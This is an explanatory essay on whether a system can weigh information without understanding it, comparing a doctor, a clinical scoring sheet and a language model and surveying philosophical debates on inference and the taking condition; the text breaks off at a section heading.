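# Can a system weigh information without understanding it, and would knowing the mechanism settle the question?

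## What it means to weigh, to understand and to find a mechanism

To weigh information is to let several pieces of it count for or against an option by different amounts, so that one can outbalance another. Courts weigh testimony, doctors weigh symptoms, and neuroscientists describe brain cells that add up evidence before an animal makes a choice. People now also say that language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, weigh information. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a system can weigh information it does not understand, and about whether finding the mechanism that does the weighing would settle the matter. The legal test of mental capacity in England and Wales already treats understanding relevant information and using or weighing it as separable abilities.

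### The same decision from a doctor, a score and a language model

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital short of breath, and the staff suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung. A scan will take hours, so somebody has to decide whether to start a blood-thinning drug now or wait. The patient has had a clot before and has one swollen, painful leg, which both make an embolism more likely. But the heart rate is normal, and the patient has a fever, which suggests a chest infection instead. A doctor thinks it over and starts the drug. A nurse adds up the points on a scoring sheet and gets a total above the threshold for treatment. A colleague types the four facts into a language model and gets a recommendation to start the drug.

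The patient is invented, but the comparison is realistic. *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening* describes a triage score for the Democratic Republic of the Congo that, much like the nurse's sheet, adds up points for each patient's signs. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and eleven language models sorted the same 30 written cases by heart risk, and five models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled benchmark.

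To use information is to make a decision that would have been different if the information had been different. We can therefore test whether the doctor, the sheet and the model all used the four facts by changing each fact and checking whether the decision changes. Removing the previous clot drops the sheet's total below the threshold, which changes its recommendation. Removing the fever doesn't change the recommendation, but it does change the total and would change the decision in a closer case, so it makes sense to count the fever as used.

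It is harder to tell from one decision whether all three weighed the facts. The sheet did, by the definition above, because its designer gave the facts different numbers of points. The language model might have weighed them too, or it might have based its recommendation on the words "previous clot" alone. Only its decisions across a series of varied cases would show which it did, and the same is true of the doctor.

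Understanding information takes more than weighing it. It means grasping what the information means and how it bears on other things. Suppose the patient also takes a beta-blocker, a common heart drug that slows the pulse. A doctor who understands what a heart rate is will see that the normal reading has lost most of its value as evidence against a clot, since the drug could have kept the pulse down even with a clot. The scoring sheet has no box for beta-blockers and gives the same total as before. The language model's answer may well mention the drug. Much of the argument is over whether that would show understanding or only the effect of training on many texts that discuss beta-blockers and heart rates together.

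### What could count as understanding

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts connect. On this view, understanding comes in degrees and is always understanding of something. The question "Does the model understand?" is therefore incomplete until it specifies what the model is supposed to understand, such as the word "clot", how clots form, or a particular patient's situation.

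They sort accounts of understanding into two main families. Model-based accounts say that understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation whose structure matches that of the target, while ability-based accounts say that it consists in what the system can do. They compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and scores 83% on a test. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction, and scores 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in test performance will favour the table, while someone who treats performance only as evidence of what is inside will favour the equation, because it contains the relation between time and distance that the table at best implies.

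The two families can agree here. Only the equation gives an answer for a time that is missing from the table, so an ability-based account can also favour the equation, provided that the ability includes handling new cases. The nurse's scoring sheet falls between the two programs. It gives a score for every combination of its four facts, including combinations nobody has met, but it can't take a fifth fact into account. Chen and colleagues also describe requirements that some people add to either family: that the system acquired its abilities through the right kind of contact with the world, or that it has some subjective experience of what it understands.

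### Having the weights and doing the weighing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses "weight" for how much something directly matters and "weighing" for how the things that matter interact to fix a verdict. It discusses the structure of standards such as morality and rationality and sets aside how people should deliberate, but the distinction also applies to deciders. For example, how heavily a previous clot counts is its weight, and setting it against a normal heart rate is weighing.

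The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes things that have weight from things that change the weight of something else. Some of these determine whether something counts as a reason at all. Coercion, for instance, may stop a promise from counting as one. Others change the weight by degree. The beta-blocker does this, since it reduces the weight of the pulse but is not itself evidence for or against a clot.

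A system can have all the weights right and still weigh the findings badly. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, found this in Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. The revised Geneva score is a published rule that gives points for eight findings and sorts patients into low, intermediate or high probability of pulmonary embolism, the disease in the invented case. They listed the findings for the model without naming the score and asked for a weight for each. The model gave the exact published points on all 20 attempts. They then had it classify all 384 patients that the score can describe. Its classifications matched the score's for 42% of them when the prompt stated each finding as present or absent, and for 63% when the prompt listed only the findings that were present.

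Nobody had told the model to apply the score, so a mismatch could mean that it was following another rule with different weights. Two other results make that unlikely to be the full explanation. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it usually named a Geneva score, and the totals it stated under that name were right 92% of the time with the shorter wording and 53% of the time with the longer one. In 2% to 3% of the comparisons between one patient and another who had the same findings plus at least one more, the model put the patient with more findings in the lower category, which no rule that only adds points can do. Heston and Hwang point out that this rate is too low to account for most of the disagreement. They also tested only one model, and the patients were simulated, so the study provides no evidence about who really had a clot. It does show that a system's ability to give the right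 weights on request is a poor guide to whether it combines them correctly.

### The simplest exact model of weighing

There is a precise way to state what correct combination would be, at least for evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The weight of evidence is the amount by which a piece of evidence raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds on a hypothesis. The statistician Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, traces the idea to Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

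weight of E = log₁₀ [ P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false) ]

and

final log-odds = initial log-odds + weight of E.

If a swollen leg is five times as common among patients with a clot as among similar patients without one, its weight is log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7. Several pieces of evidence simply add, as long as they are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Starting from even odds, where the log-odds are zero, the log₁₀ odds then equal the sum of the weights. Here is the sum for the patient, with invented weights:

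| Fact | Weight | Multiplies the odds of a clot by |
|---|---|---|
| Previous clot | +0.9 | 7.9 |
| Swollen, painful leg | +0.7 | 5.0 |
| Normal heart rate | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| Fever | −0.3 | 0.50 |
| All four | +0.8 | 6.3 |

The sum is 0.8, and 10 to the power 0.8 is about 6.3, so the odds are about 6.3 to 1 in favour of a clot. The probability is 6.3 divided by 7.3, or about 0.86. Without the previous clot, the sum would be −0.1 and the probability about 0.44. If the sheet's rule is to treat whenever the sum is above zero, removing that fact reverses the recommendation. If the heart rate is ignored entirely because of the beta-blocker, the sum rises to 1.3 and the probability to about 0.95.

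The starting point matters a good deal. If only one in eleven such patients has a clot, the initial log-odds are −1, and the same four facts raise the probability to only 0.39. Swelling and pain in the same leg often have the same cause, so a sheet that gave each its full weight would count some of the evidence twice. Addition also fails in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Heat and rain are each a reason to skip a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes heat easier to bear. Good notes that the right action will usually depend on what is at stake as well as on the probability, so a probability of 0.86 might justify a drug but not an operation.

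The same equation can describe both what the evidence supports and what a decider does. The weights in the table come from an experiment that Yang and Shadlen reported in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons* (2007). They trained two monkeys to choose between a red and a green target after seeing four shapes. The sum of the shapes' preset weights determined the log₁₀ odds that choosing red would bring the reward. Yang and Shadlen then used the monkeys' choices to estimate how much weight each monkey gave each shape. These weights were in nearly the same order as the preset ones, though neither monkey had them exactly right and one was clearly more accurate than the other.

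Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, did something similar with 25 physicians and 12 language models. Each chose between two defensible recommendations in 50 clinical dilemmas, where a patient's wishes might conflict with, for example, avoiding harm. The study modelled both groups' choices with the same log-odds equation, which has a fitted weight for each of four values. The weights were measurably unequal in 10 of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. The exact figures deserve some caution, because they depend on how reviewers had labelled each option, and physicians who labelled the cases afresh often disagreed with one another. Still, the same equation can summarise the choices of a person and of a language model. It describes how choices depend on facts but not what produces that dependence, and it would look the same whether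 or not the decider understood anything.

### Finding a mechanism

Asking what produces the pattern means looking for a mechanism, a set of organised parts and activities that together produce an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes explaining the behaviour of a whole in this way, by how its components are organised and what they do. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies the approach to neural networks. In this kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers break a network's behaviour into smaller operations, find the parts that carry them out, and sometimes reassemble those parts in a working model. One of Rabiza's examples is a study of how an image-recognition network detects curves. Units in the early layers respond to simple edge-like patterns, later units combine these into lines, and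 still later ones combine the lines into curves.

The first clue to a mechanism is usually a correlation between something inside the system and its decision, but such a correlation can mislead. If the scoring sheet ran on a hospital computer with an amber lamp that lit whenever the total passed zero, the lamp would match the recommendation perfectly, yet unscrewing the bulb would change no recommendation. Papineau lists the ways two quantities can be causally linked: either may cause the other, or both may have a common cause. Here the common cause is the total. The same problem is serious in Yang and Shadlen's study, which found neurons whose firing rose and fell with the summed weight of the shapes. They recorded the neurons without altering them, and recording alone cannot show whether the neurons drove the choice or reflected a calculation made elsewhere.

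Unscrewing the bulb is an intervention, which means changing one part of a system while holding the rest as fixed as possible, to see what that part contributes. Judea Pearl and James Woodward use interventions to explain causation itself. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses both accounts.

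Researchers can find out what information a system uses by changing its inputs, without looking inside it. To find out which parts weigh that information, they have to intervene on the parts. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) had language models audit small neural networks built for clinical prediction. Weights here are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and a single one rarely corresponds to how much some fact counts. Given a tool for running calculations, the models accurately audited networks with up to 38,401 weights, and they did as well when they could not see the weights. Without the tool, they could read small networks from their weights but not larger ones. A complete list of a network's weights is therefore not yet an account of its mechanism.

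### How a language model gets from text to text

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer draws in information from the lists of earlier tokens, so the numbers for "rate" can come to reflect that the word appeared in "normal heart rate" and that the patient takes a beta-blocker. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the process again. Any reasoning the model writes out before its answer therefore becomes part of the input for the words that follow.

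For such a system to weigh the four facts, activity that began with "previous clot" and activity that began with "fever" must meet somewhere in the layers and push the probabilities of "start" and "wait" in opposite directions by different amounts. Researchers can test whether this happens because they can read every number in the process, change one, and rerun the same text with everything else untouched, which nobody can do with a living brain.

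### Used, used soundly, understood

Even a successful test of that kind would answer only one of three questions: whether the decision depends on the information, whether it does so soundly, and whether the system understands the information.

A decision is sound if the process that reached it responds to what the information supports. Reliabilist philosophers similarly judge a belief by whether the kind of process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. A sound decision can still turn out wrong. At a probability of 0.86, about one patient in seven with these facts has no clot, and starting the drug may have been sound for that patient too. A doctor who gives the drug to everybody will usually be right about patients like this one, but those decisions are unsound because they ignore the facts. The model in Heston and Hwang's study did use the findings, since its answers varied with them.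 But many of its answers also changed when the wording changed and the patient stayed exactly the same, which is a failure of soundness whether or not the model understands. A doctor who understands every fact about the patient can also decide unsoundly, for example by giving the swollen leg far too much weight after missing a clot the week before.

There are three views of how understanding relates to weighing information. The first is that weighing requires understanding. On this view, the doctor weighs the previous clot because she understands it as a reason to treat, while the sheet only adds numbers that other people chose. The second is that information can be weighed without being understood, so the sheet weighs facts as truly as the doctor does, because it lets them count for different amounts. The third is that understanding is itself an organised way of using information. On this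 view, the sheet falls short of understanding because it can do little with a heart rate beyond adding its points. A system would understand heart rates better if it could also revise the weight of a pulse on learning that the patient takes a beta-blocker, and explain what would follow if the patient stopped taking it.

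## The view that weighing information requires understanding it

The doctor and the scoring sheet both recommend the drug partly because of the previous clot. The argument that only the doctor weighed the clot comes mainly from philosophical work on inference, which is reasoning from some beliefs to a further one. Many philosophers think that a person who infers has to see the starting beliefs, or premises, as supporting the conclusion. If weighing is similar, a system that has no idea how a fact bears on a decision can't weigh that fact, even if its decisions closely follow the fact.

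### Inferring and merely coming to believe

The logician Gottlob Frege described inferring as judging something to be true because one is aware of other truths that justify it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, loosens this description in two ways. People often infer from false beliefs, so the thinker only has to judge the premises true. People also reason badly, so the premises don't have to justify the conclusion, as long as the thinker takes them to. The resulting taking condition holds that anyone who infers must take "his premises to support his conclusion" and must draw the conclusion because of this.

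When somebody remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet, the memory causes the new belief, but Boghossian argues that causation is not enough for inference. In an example he takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, which leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. He didn't infer the stain from seeing Aline. That chain is roundabout, but a direct cause isn't enough either. Boghossian describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always and immediately triggers the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, though he hasn't concluded the second from the first.

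One obvious repair, proposed by Hilary Kornblith, is to count a transition as reasoning if the mental states involved interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, replies that the depressive's thoughts do that too, since the content of the first thought sets off the second. The other obvious repair is to require that the first thought really support the second. But then bad reasoning would not count as reasoning, and a doctor who treated a fever as strong evidence of a clot could not be making a mistake in her reasoning. Boghossian concludes that the depressive fails to infer because he doesn't take his having fun to support anything about suffering.

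Markos Valaris (2020) gives an example closer to the scoring sheet in *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*. Jacinta hears the doorbell and comes to believe that Amit is home. She might believe this out of sheer habit, because some strange wiring in her brain connects the sound to the belief, or because she infers it. The bell makes a difference to her belief in all three cases, so we could not tell them apart by comparing what she believes when it rings with what she believes when it doesn't. Valaris argues that she treats the bell as a reason to think Amit is home only when she infers it.

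### Awareness and responsibility

Boghossian applies the taking condition only to reasoning that a person performs. He does not apply it to other things that psychologists call inference, such as the processing that turns light on the retina into a view of a room. Under his self-awareness condition, the person reasoning is "either aware, or can become aware, of why" he moves from some beliefs to others. The conclusion about the wet streets is quick and effortless, but it meets this condition as long as the person could become aware of the reason for it.

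He argues for the condition by imagining someone who goes through the premises and then has a conclusion occur to her, perhaps with a feeling that it is right. If she were fully rational, she would ask whether to endorse it, and to answer she would have to lay out how the premises lead to it. Some reasoning therefore has to be open to the reasoner from beginning to end, or nobody could check the conclusions that automatic processes produce.

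The 2019 paper connects this with responsibility. We criticise people as less rational for making hasty or biased inferences. We don't criticise anyone for seeing the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, or a colour-blind man for misjudging colours when he doesn't know he is colour-blind. Boghossian explains that a person infers because she approves of the step, while a wired-in transition needs nobody's approval and so could lead from any thought to any other. A creature's brain could be wired to take it straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, with no proof in between. The step would never lead it from truth to falsehood, but it would not be an inference, because the creature sees no connection between the axioms and the theorem.

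Mark Richard objects that people can be responsible for things they don't do themselves. A vice-president for quality control is responsible for widgets that other people assemble. A person might likewise be responsible for conclusions that hidden processes produce, since she can check them and drop the bad ones. Boghossian answers that this makes her responsible for keeping a belief, as she would be even if it had come from mere association, but doesn't account for responsibility for the reasoning itself. That seems right, but it also limits what we can infer from responsibility. A doctor who acts on an unchecked hunch is at fault wherever the hunch came from, so her being at fault doesn't show that she weighed anything.

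Another of Richard's cases is harder to set aside. It suddenly strikes him that two acquaintances he has seen at many conferences are sleeping together, but he can't say which memories led him to think so. Boghossian classes this as an intuition with a causal history and denies that it is clearly an inference. If we say the same about an experienced doctor who can tell at a glance that a patient is seriously ill but can't say how, then the doctor has not weighed the signs. Some people will see that as a reason to doubt the self-awareness condition.

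### Inferring while doubting the inference

Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, thinks that "taking" is too vague to start from, because proponents of any theory of inference can define it to suit their theory. He starts from a kind of remark that nobody could sensibly make, as if the doctor said, "She has had a clot before; therefore this is probably a clot. But the inference from the first to the second is not a good one." This resembles G. E. Moore's paradox, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Hlobil's principle is that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer something while judging that the inference is bad. He restricts the principle to single steps, since a person can sensibly suspect that a long proof contains an error somewhere.

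Hlobil is puzzled by how judging that the premises don't support the conclusion could conflict with an inference, since an inference is a step and doesn't seem to state anything. The conflict makes sense if a person who infers is already committed to the premises supporting the conclusion. He thinks this is also why the taking condition seems so plausible. When we try to imagine somebody who infers without taking the premises to support the conclusion, we end up imagining somebody who could calmly add that the premises don't support it. In *Inferring by Attaching Force* (2019), he extends the point to suspended judgment, arguing that it is also irrational to draw a conclusion while thinking that, for all one knows, the inference is bad.

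The depressive, by contrast, can coherently say that thoughts of fun always make him think of suffering but that fun is no evidence of suffering. Jacinta could say something similar about her strange wiring. So the oddity seems to separate inference from mere causation without relying on any theory of taking.

This argument supports only the part of the taking condition that says people who infer are committed to their premises supporting the conclusion. It doesn't show that they draw the conclusion because of that commitment, a claim Hlobil leaves aside. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way also say that they can explain the irrationality without any taking. A small child who lacks the concept of support can presumably still infer, but could never make the absurd remark. Hlobil replies that the child's state of mind would still conflict with that of an adult who thought the premises irrelevant.

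### From inferring to weighing

Boghossian's condition is about belief, but starting a drug is an action. Valaris states a broader version that covers any response a person can reason her way to, including an intention. On this version, the response must be explained partly by her taking something about her situation to warrant it. Applied to weighing, this would require a doctor who weighs the previous clot against the normal heart rate to take each to count for or against treatment, and one to count for more than the other. Seeing how the facts bear on the decision is part of understanding them.

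Valaris also gives a reason to think that rules can't replace this grasp. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning new information can make a conclusion unreasonable even though the premises are still true. If Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to infer that Tweety can fly, but not after learning that Tweety is an emu. Jacinta's inference that Amit is home may depend on her knowing that he went out without his keys and was due straight back. She doesn't follow the rule "whenever the doorbell rings, believe that Amit is home", and Valaris doubts that anyone could write down the rule she does follow. He concludes that working out what a situation supports is an achievement in its own right, which a person can get right or wrong.

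The beta-blocker is an exception to the usual inference, like the news that Tweety is an emu, and the scoring sheet has no rule for it. This is a problem for short lists of explicit rules, such as the sheet. It is much less clearly a problem for a language model, since training on enormous amounts of text could make a model sensitive to many such exceptions without anybody having listed them.

*Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) discusses Carl Wellman's account of weighing reasons in his 1971 book *Challenge and Response*. Wellman preferred to compare weighing reasons to hefting objects in one's hands. A person who hefts two objects can tell that one is heavier without units or any "automatic procedure that would dispense with individual judgment". He thought a balance, with the reasons for something in one pan and the reasons against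 it in the other, was the wrong picture because it suggests that everybody could read off the same result.

The same paper supports him with arithmetic. Suppose there are four strong reasons for a proposal, and five moderate and five weak reasons against it. If strong, moderate and weak reasons get 3, 2 and 1 points, the proposal loses by 12 to 15. If they get 10, 5 and 2 points, it wins by 40 to 35. (The paper mistakenly swaps these two verdicts, but the choice of numbers does reverse the result.) The words "strong", "moderate" and "weak" don't determine which numbers to use, so somebody has to judge how much the reasons matter before adding up the points.

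This argument works better for some decisions than for others. How strongly a swollen leg suggests a clot depends on how often people with and without clots have one, so the number assigned to it is not arbitrary in the way that 3 or 10 points are. Wellman's point is more convincing when a doctor has to weigh a patient's dislike of injections against a small gain in safety, because no frequency determines how much each should count. The comparison with hefting also fits poorly with the view that weighing requires understanding. A person can tell which of two stones is heavier without knowing why things have weight, and the 2010 paper describes the person doing the hefting as "a comparative weighing machine". Even if no formula can replace judgment, it doesn't follow that judgment involves understanding. The argument needs the taking condition to establish that, and the condition faces an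 old difficulty.

### The Tortoise's regress

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in 1895, imagines Achilles trying to make a tortoise accept a simple conclusion from geometry. It goes like this:

1. The Tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It has not yet accepted Z, that the two sides are equal to each other.
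2. Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has him write C down with the others. It now accepts A, B and C, and still doesn't accept Z.
3. Achilles says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise treats this as one more claim, D, and accepts that too.
4. The same thing happens with E, and so on without end. When the narrator comes back months later, Achilles is still writing.

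Suppose that taking is a belief. The doctor believes that the patient has had a clot before and that a previous clot makes a new one more likely. The second belief has no effect until she applies it to the first. If applying it means taking the two beliefs together to support the conclusion, she needs a third belief, which she then has to apply to the other two, and so on. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes this problem from the question of how people come to take premises to support a conclusion. If they do so by inference, that inference needs an earlier taking, so there is also a regress backwards.

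One might try to stop the regress by saying that the belief about support stays in the background and never becomes a premise. Boghossian objects that a premise differs from a background belief in that the conclusion rests on it, and that the task of a theory of inference is to explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on a belief.

Hlobil has a separate argument that taking can't be a belief. The mathematician G. H. Hardy once remarked that his taxi had a dull number, 1729. Srinivasa Ramanujan replied that it is the smallest number that can be written as the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Suppose Ramanujan saw this in a single step. Hardy could believe, on Ramanujan's word, that this follows from the number being 1729, but he still couldn't make Ramanujan's inference. He could only make a different one, with what Ramanujan told him as an extra premise. Similarly, a nurse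 can believe, on the word of the sheet's designer, that a previous clot supports treatment without seeing the connection herself.

### Taking without a further belief

If taking is not a belief, it might be an intuition, meaning that it strikes the thinker that the premises support the conclusion. Boghossian came to favour this in 2018 as an account of where takings come from, because intuitions don't have to be inferred from anything. Hlobil objects that intuitions commit people too weakly. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, and this is not irrational. But it is always irrational to draw a conclusion while believing that the premises don't support it, so taking must involve more than how things seem.

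Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, raises another objection to the account on which taking is only a seeming. Tom believes that certain spots on the face are a demon's mark and that anyone who has them will soon die. He sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so they do support his conclusion. Tom's reasoning still seems irrational, and Valaris thinks the fault must lie in his taking the spots to be evidence because of his belief about demons. But a seeming can't be rational or irrational, so the account has trouble explaining what is wrong with Tom's reasoning.

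In 2012 Boghossian preferred to say that taking consists in following a rule, such as the rule that lets a thinker go from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". This explains how people can reason about things they barely understand. Almost anyone who is told that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that a certain space-time is of that kind, can conclude that it has no Cauchy surface. But following a rule seems to involve inference. Somebody who follows the rule of answering every email at once has to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it. If every inference follows a rule and following a rule always requires an inference, each inference would require another before it, and nobody could ever make one.

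Boghossian rejects two accounts of rule-following. He argues that if following a rule is just being disposed to act in line with it, nothing distinguishes inference from one thought regularly causing another. If a hidden mechanism applies the rule, the person isn't aware of why she reaches her conclusion. He therefore treats rule-following as a basic notion that can't be analysed further. Hlobil finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why it is odd to make an inference one believes to be bad, or why it is equally odd to follow a rule one believes to be wrong.

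By 2018 Boghossian was more hopeful. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left, and a forehand if it comes to her right, acts on that general intention without making an inference at each stroke. Perhaps a taking can guide a conclusion in the same direct way. This answers Carroll, but it makes a critic's question harder to avoid. If a general intention can guide a stroke with no further step, why can't the premises lead to a conclusion with no taking in between? Boghossian would presumably reply that the player has an aim, which the depressive lacks, and that an account of inference has to include an aim.

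Hlobil himself proposes that taking is part of the inference, and he compares inferring with judging. To judge that the patient has a clot is to take it to be true that she has one, without needing a second judgment that the first is true. He suggests that inferring is likewise a single act directed at the premises and the conclusion together, and that to perform this act is to take the premises to support the conclusion. The Tortoise can't ask for another premise, because there is no separate taking that still has to be applied. The account also explains why nobody can acquire a taking by being told about it.

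This proposal deals with the regress better than the other two, but it has problems. If the taking is the inference, it can't also cause the thinker to draw the conclusion, so anyone who accepts the proposal has to revise or drop the second half of Boghossian's condition. Hlobil also describes inferring mainly by what it rules out, such as calmly believing that the inference is bad, and says little about what has to happen in a thinker for an inference to occur. That makes the account hard to apply to an unfamiliar kind of system.

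Valaris connects reasoning with understanding more directly. He proposes that understanding a statement means knowing which possibilities would make it true, and that accepting it means ruling out the others. According to *What Reasoning Might Be*, premises support a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possibility they leave open. If reasoning works with these possibilities, nobody can reason without understanding. But the paper deals almost entirely with simple reasoning about what is true, and the account doesn't yet cover weighing. A previous clot and a swollen leg, for example, make a new clot more likely but don't rule out the possibility that the patient has none.

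Some philosophers think these difficulties are a reason to give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that hidden mechanisms can't satisfy it, and concludes that we should drop it. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Susanna Siegel, like McHugh and Way, defends an account of inference without it.

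### A system with inputs and weights but no grasp of them

In the 2018 paper, Boghossian himself excludes machines from the kind of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge. He says that such an inference makes the premises the thinker's basis for the conclusion, lets us assess that basis as good or bad, and makes the thinker responsible for having reasoned well or badly. He excludes machines because "we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning"; at most, we hold their designers, builders or users responsible. By this standard, the designer of the scoring sheet weighed the previous clot when she decided how many points to give it, and the sheet only stores the result. The nurse may take the total to support treatment, but she hasn't weighed one fact against another either.

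Boghossian also doubts that non-human animals qualify, because he doubts that they could have reasoned otherwise. If they don't qualify, the monkeys in Yang and Shadlen's experiment did not weigh the shapes they saw, even though their choices gave the shapes weights in nearly the correct order. This implication is a serious drawback of excluding the scoring sheet in this way.

With language models, the appeal to responsibility may be circular. People may decline to hold a model responsible because they already think it understands nothing, and then its lack of responsibility is no further evidence that it doesn't. Boghossian quotes a different test, which Philip Pettit offered in 2007. Pettit's robots can't reason because they can't ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another and let the answer guide them. A language model can write out that question and an answer, and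 the answer can affect what it writes next. To exclude the model, a defender of the view would have to argue that it writes the question without grasping what the question means. That argument is close to the intuition behind John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about following rules for symbols without knowing what they mean. It also wouldn't settle the matter if the model cited the previous clot when somebody asked for its reasons. Boghossian rejects the idea that a person's reasons are whatever she would cite if asked. Citing a reason can be very good evidence that she acted on it, but it can't be what made it her reason.

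A thinker can meet the taking condition without understanding why her premises support her conclusion. Boghossian counts it as inference even when she has no idea what principle makes them support it and it only seems to her that they do. Tom completely misunderstands the spots but still takes them as evidence. A doctor who has forgotten why a previous clot raises the risk of another can still weigh that clot if she takes it to raise the risk and decides partly because of that. So a system could weigh its inputs without understanding why they matter, but it would have to take them to matter. The scoring sheet doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't take anything to be the case.

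Boghossian doesn't mind people using the word "inference" for machines too, as long as they remember the difference in what we can hold a thinker responsible for. If we treat "weighing" the same way, the sheet weighs the facts in a broad sense, and the taking condition applies only to weighing that a decider can be blamed for doing badly.

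## The view that information can be weighed without being understood

The scoring sheet fails the taking condition, but this matters only if the condition is true. Several philosophers argue that it is false even for people, who often reach conclusions without knowing what led them there. Psychologists and biologists have studied simple formulas, and even a single cell, that set one consideration against another with no apparent understanding of either. On this view, a doctor could weigh a previous clot without understanding it, though understanding it may help her weigh it well.

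### Conclusions whose grounds go unnoticed

In *Inference without Reckoning*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel describes a customer in a post office who listens while the clerk discusses the cost of a package with the person ahead. It strikes him that the clerk is kind. He is responding to her friendly manner, her face, her tone of voice and the way she handles the packages, but he couldn't say what about her led him to think so, or what connects it with kindness.

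Another of her cases is closer to weighing. Someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza wants no more after one, and concludes that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, the eater is responding to four things: the pepperoni tastes very salty, it looks greasy, it reminds her of a person she dislikes who loves pepperoni, and she has suddenly felt the force of moral arguments against eating meat. Her conclusion would weaken if the next bites were less salty, the greasy look turned out to be glare from the lights, the person she dislikes gave up pepperoni, and the moral arguments no longer moved her.

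Boghossian's self-awareness condition implies that neither of these people has inferred anything, because neither can become aware of why they reached their conclusion. Siegel finds this implausible, since both conclusions have what she considers the mark of inference, epistemic dependence. A conclusion depends epistemically on its grounds if how well justified it is depends on how good they are. An enemy's fondness for pepperoni is a poor reason to think a pizza is bad, and saltiness is perhaps a better one, so the diner's conclusion is more reasonable if it came from the salt. Association is different because someone who thinks of pepper whenever he thinks of salt hasn't drawn a conclusion about pepper, good or bad.

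The same test counts against Boghossian's treatment of Richard, who was suddenly convinced that two acquaintances were sleeping together. Boghossian called this an intuition with a causal history. But Richard's conviction would surely be better justified if it came from glances he had seen them exchange than from the colour of their clothes. If its history were merely causal, its source wouldn't affect how well justified it was.

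### Why a weaker taking condition doesn't help

Siegel distinguishes two things that a person may be unable to discover by reflection. In premise-state unawareness, the person can't discover that she has registered some fact, as when the diner doesn't realise that the pizza has reminded her of her enemy. In response-unawareness, she can't discover that the fact led her to her conclusion. For example, the customer may know that the clerk has a friendly manner without knowing that this is why he thinks she is kind.

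A defender of the taking condition could try to accommodate these cases by dropping the demand for self-awareness and keeping the taking. The customer would then still take something to support his conclusion, perhaps that the clerk has some features that show kindness, though he has no idea which. Siegel replies that this vague thought can't be why he reached his conclusion, because the particular features led him to both the conclusion and the thought.

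Alternatively, he might take specifically her manner, voice and face to show kindness, without ever being able to discover that he does. This hidden taking could cause his conclusion. But Siegel finds it hard to say what it would add to the fact that he responds to those features, and it would still have to escape the Tortoise's regress. It also gives up the self-awareness that made the taking condition attractive.

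She proposes instead that to infer is to respond to information in a distinctive way that produces a conclusion. By responding, the person acknowledges that the information supports the conclusion, and needs no further state that represents this support. She compares this to a joke that really is funny to someone who will never work out why, or to anger that fits a situation although the angry person can't say what was wrong with it.

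Siegel explains the distinctive response mostly by contrast. Someone may know that a café closes on Mondays and still plan to have lunch there on Monday. That person hasn't responded to the closure at all, even by judging it unimportant. Siegel calls this bypassing the evidence. She cites a virtual-reality experiment in which people had to pick tall yellow blocks off a moving belt and put them to one side. Some blocks shrank after being picked up, and many people still put them with the tall ones. The distinction matters for weighing because a doctor who gives a fever almost no weight has done something different from a doctor who never took it into account, even if both prescribe the same drug.

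Siegel says she is illuminating inference without analysing it, so her account, like Hlobil's, is hard to apply to an unfamiliar kind of system. Her cases are good evidence that people can weigh things without knowing that they are doing so, but none involves someone who weighs information without understanding what it means. The customer, for example, knows what a friendly manner is and what kindness is, and is unaware only of how he got from one to the other.

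### Knowing who is at the door

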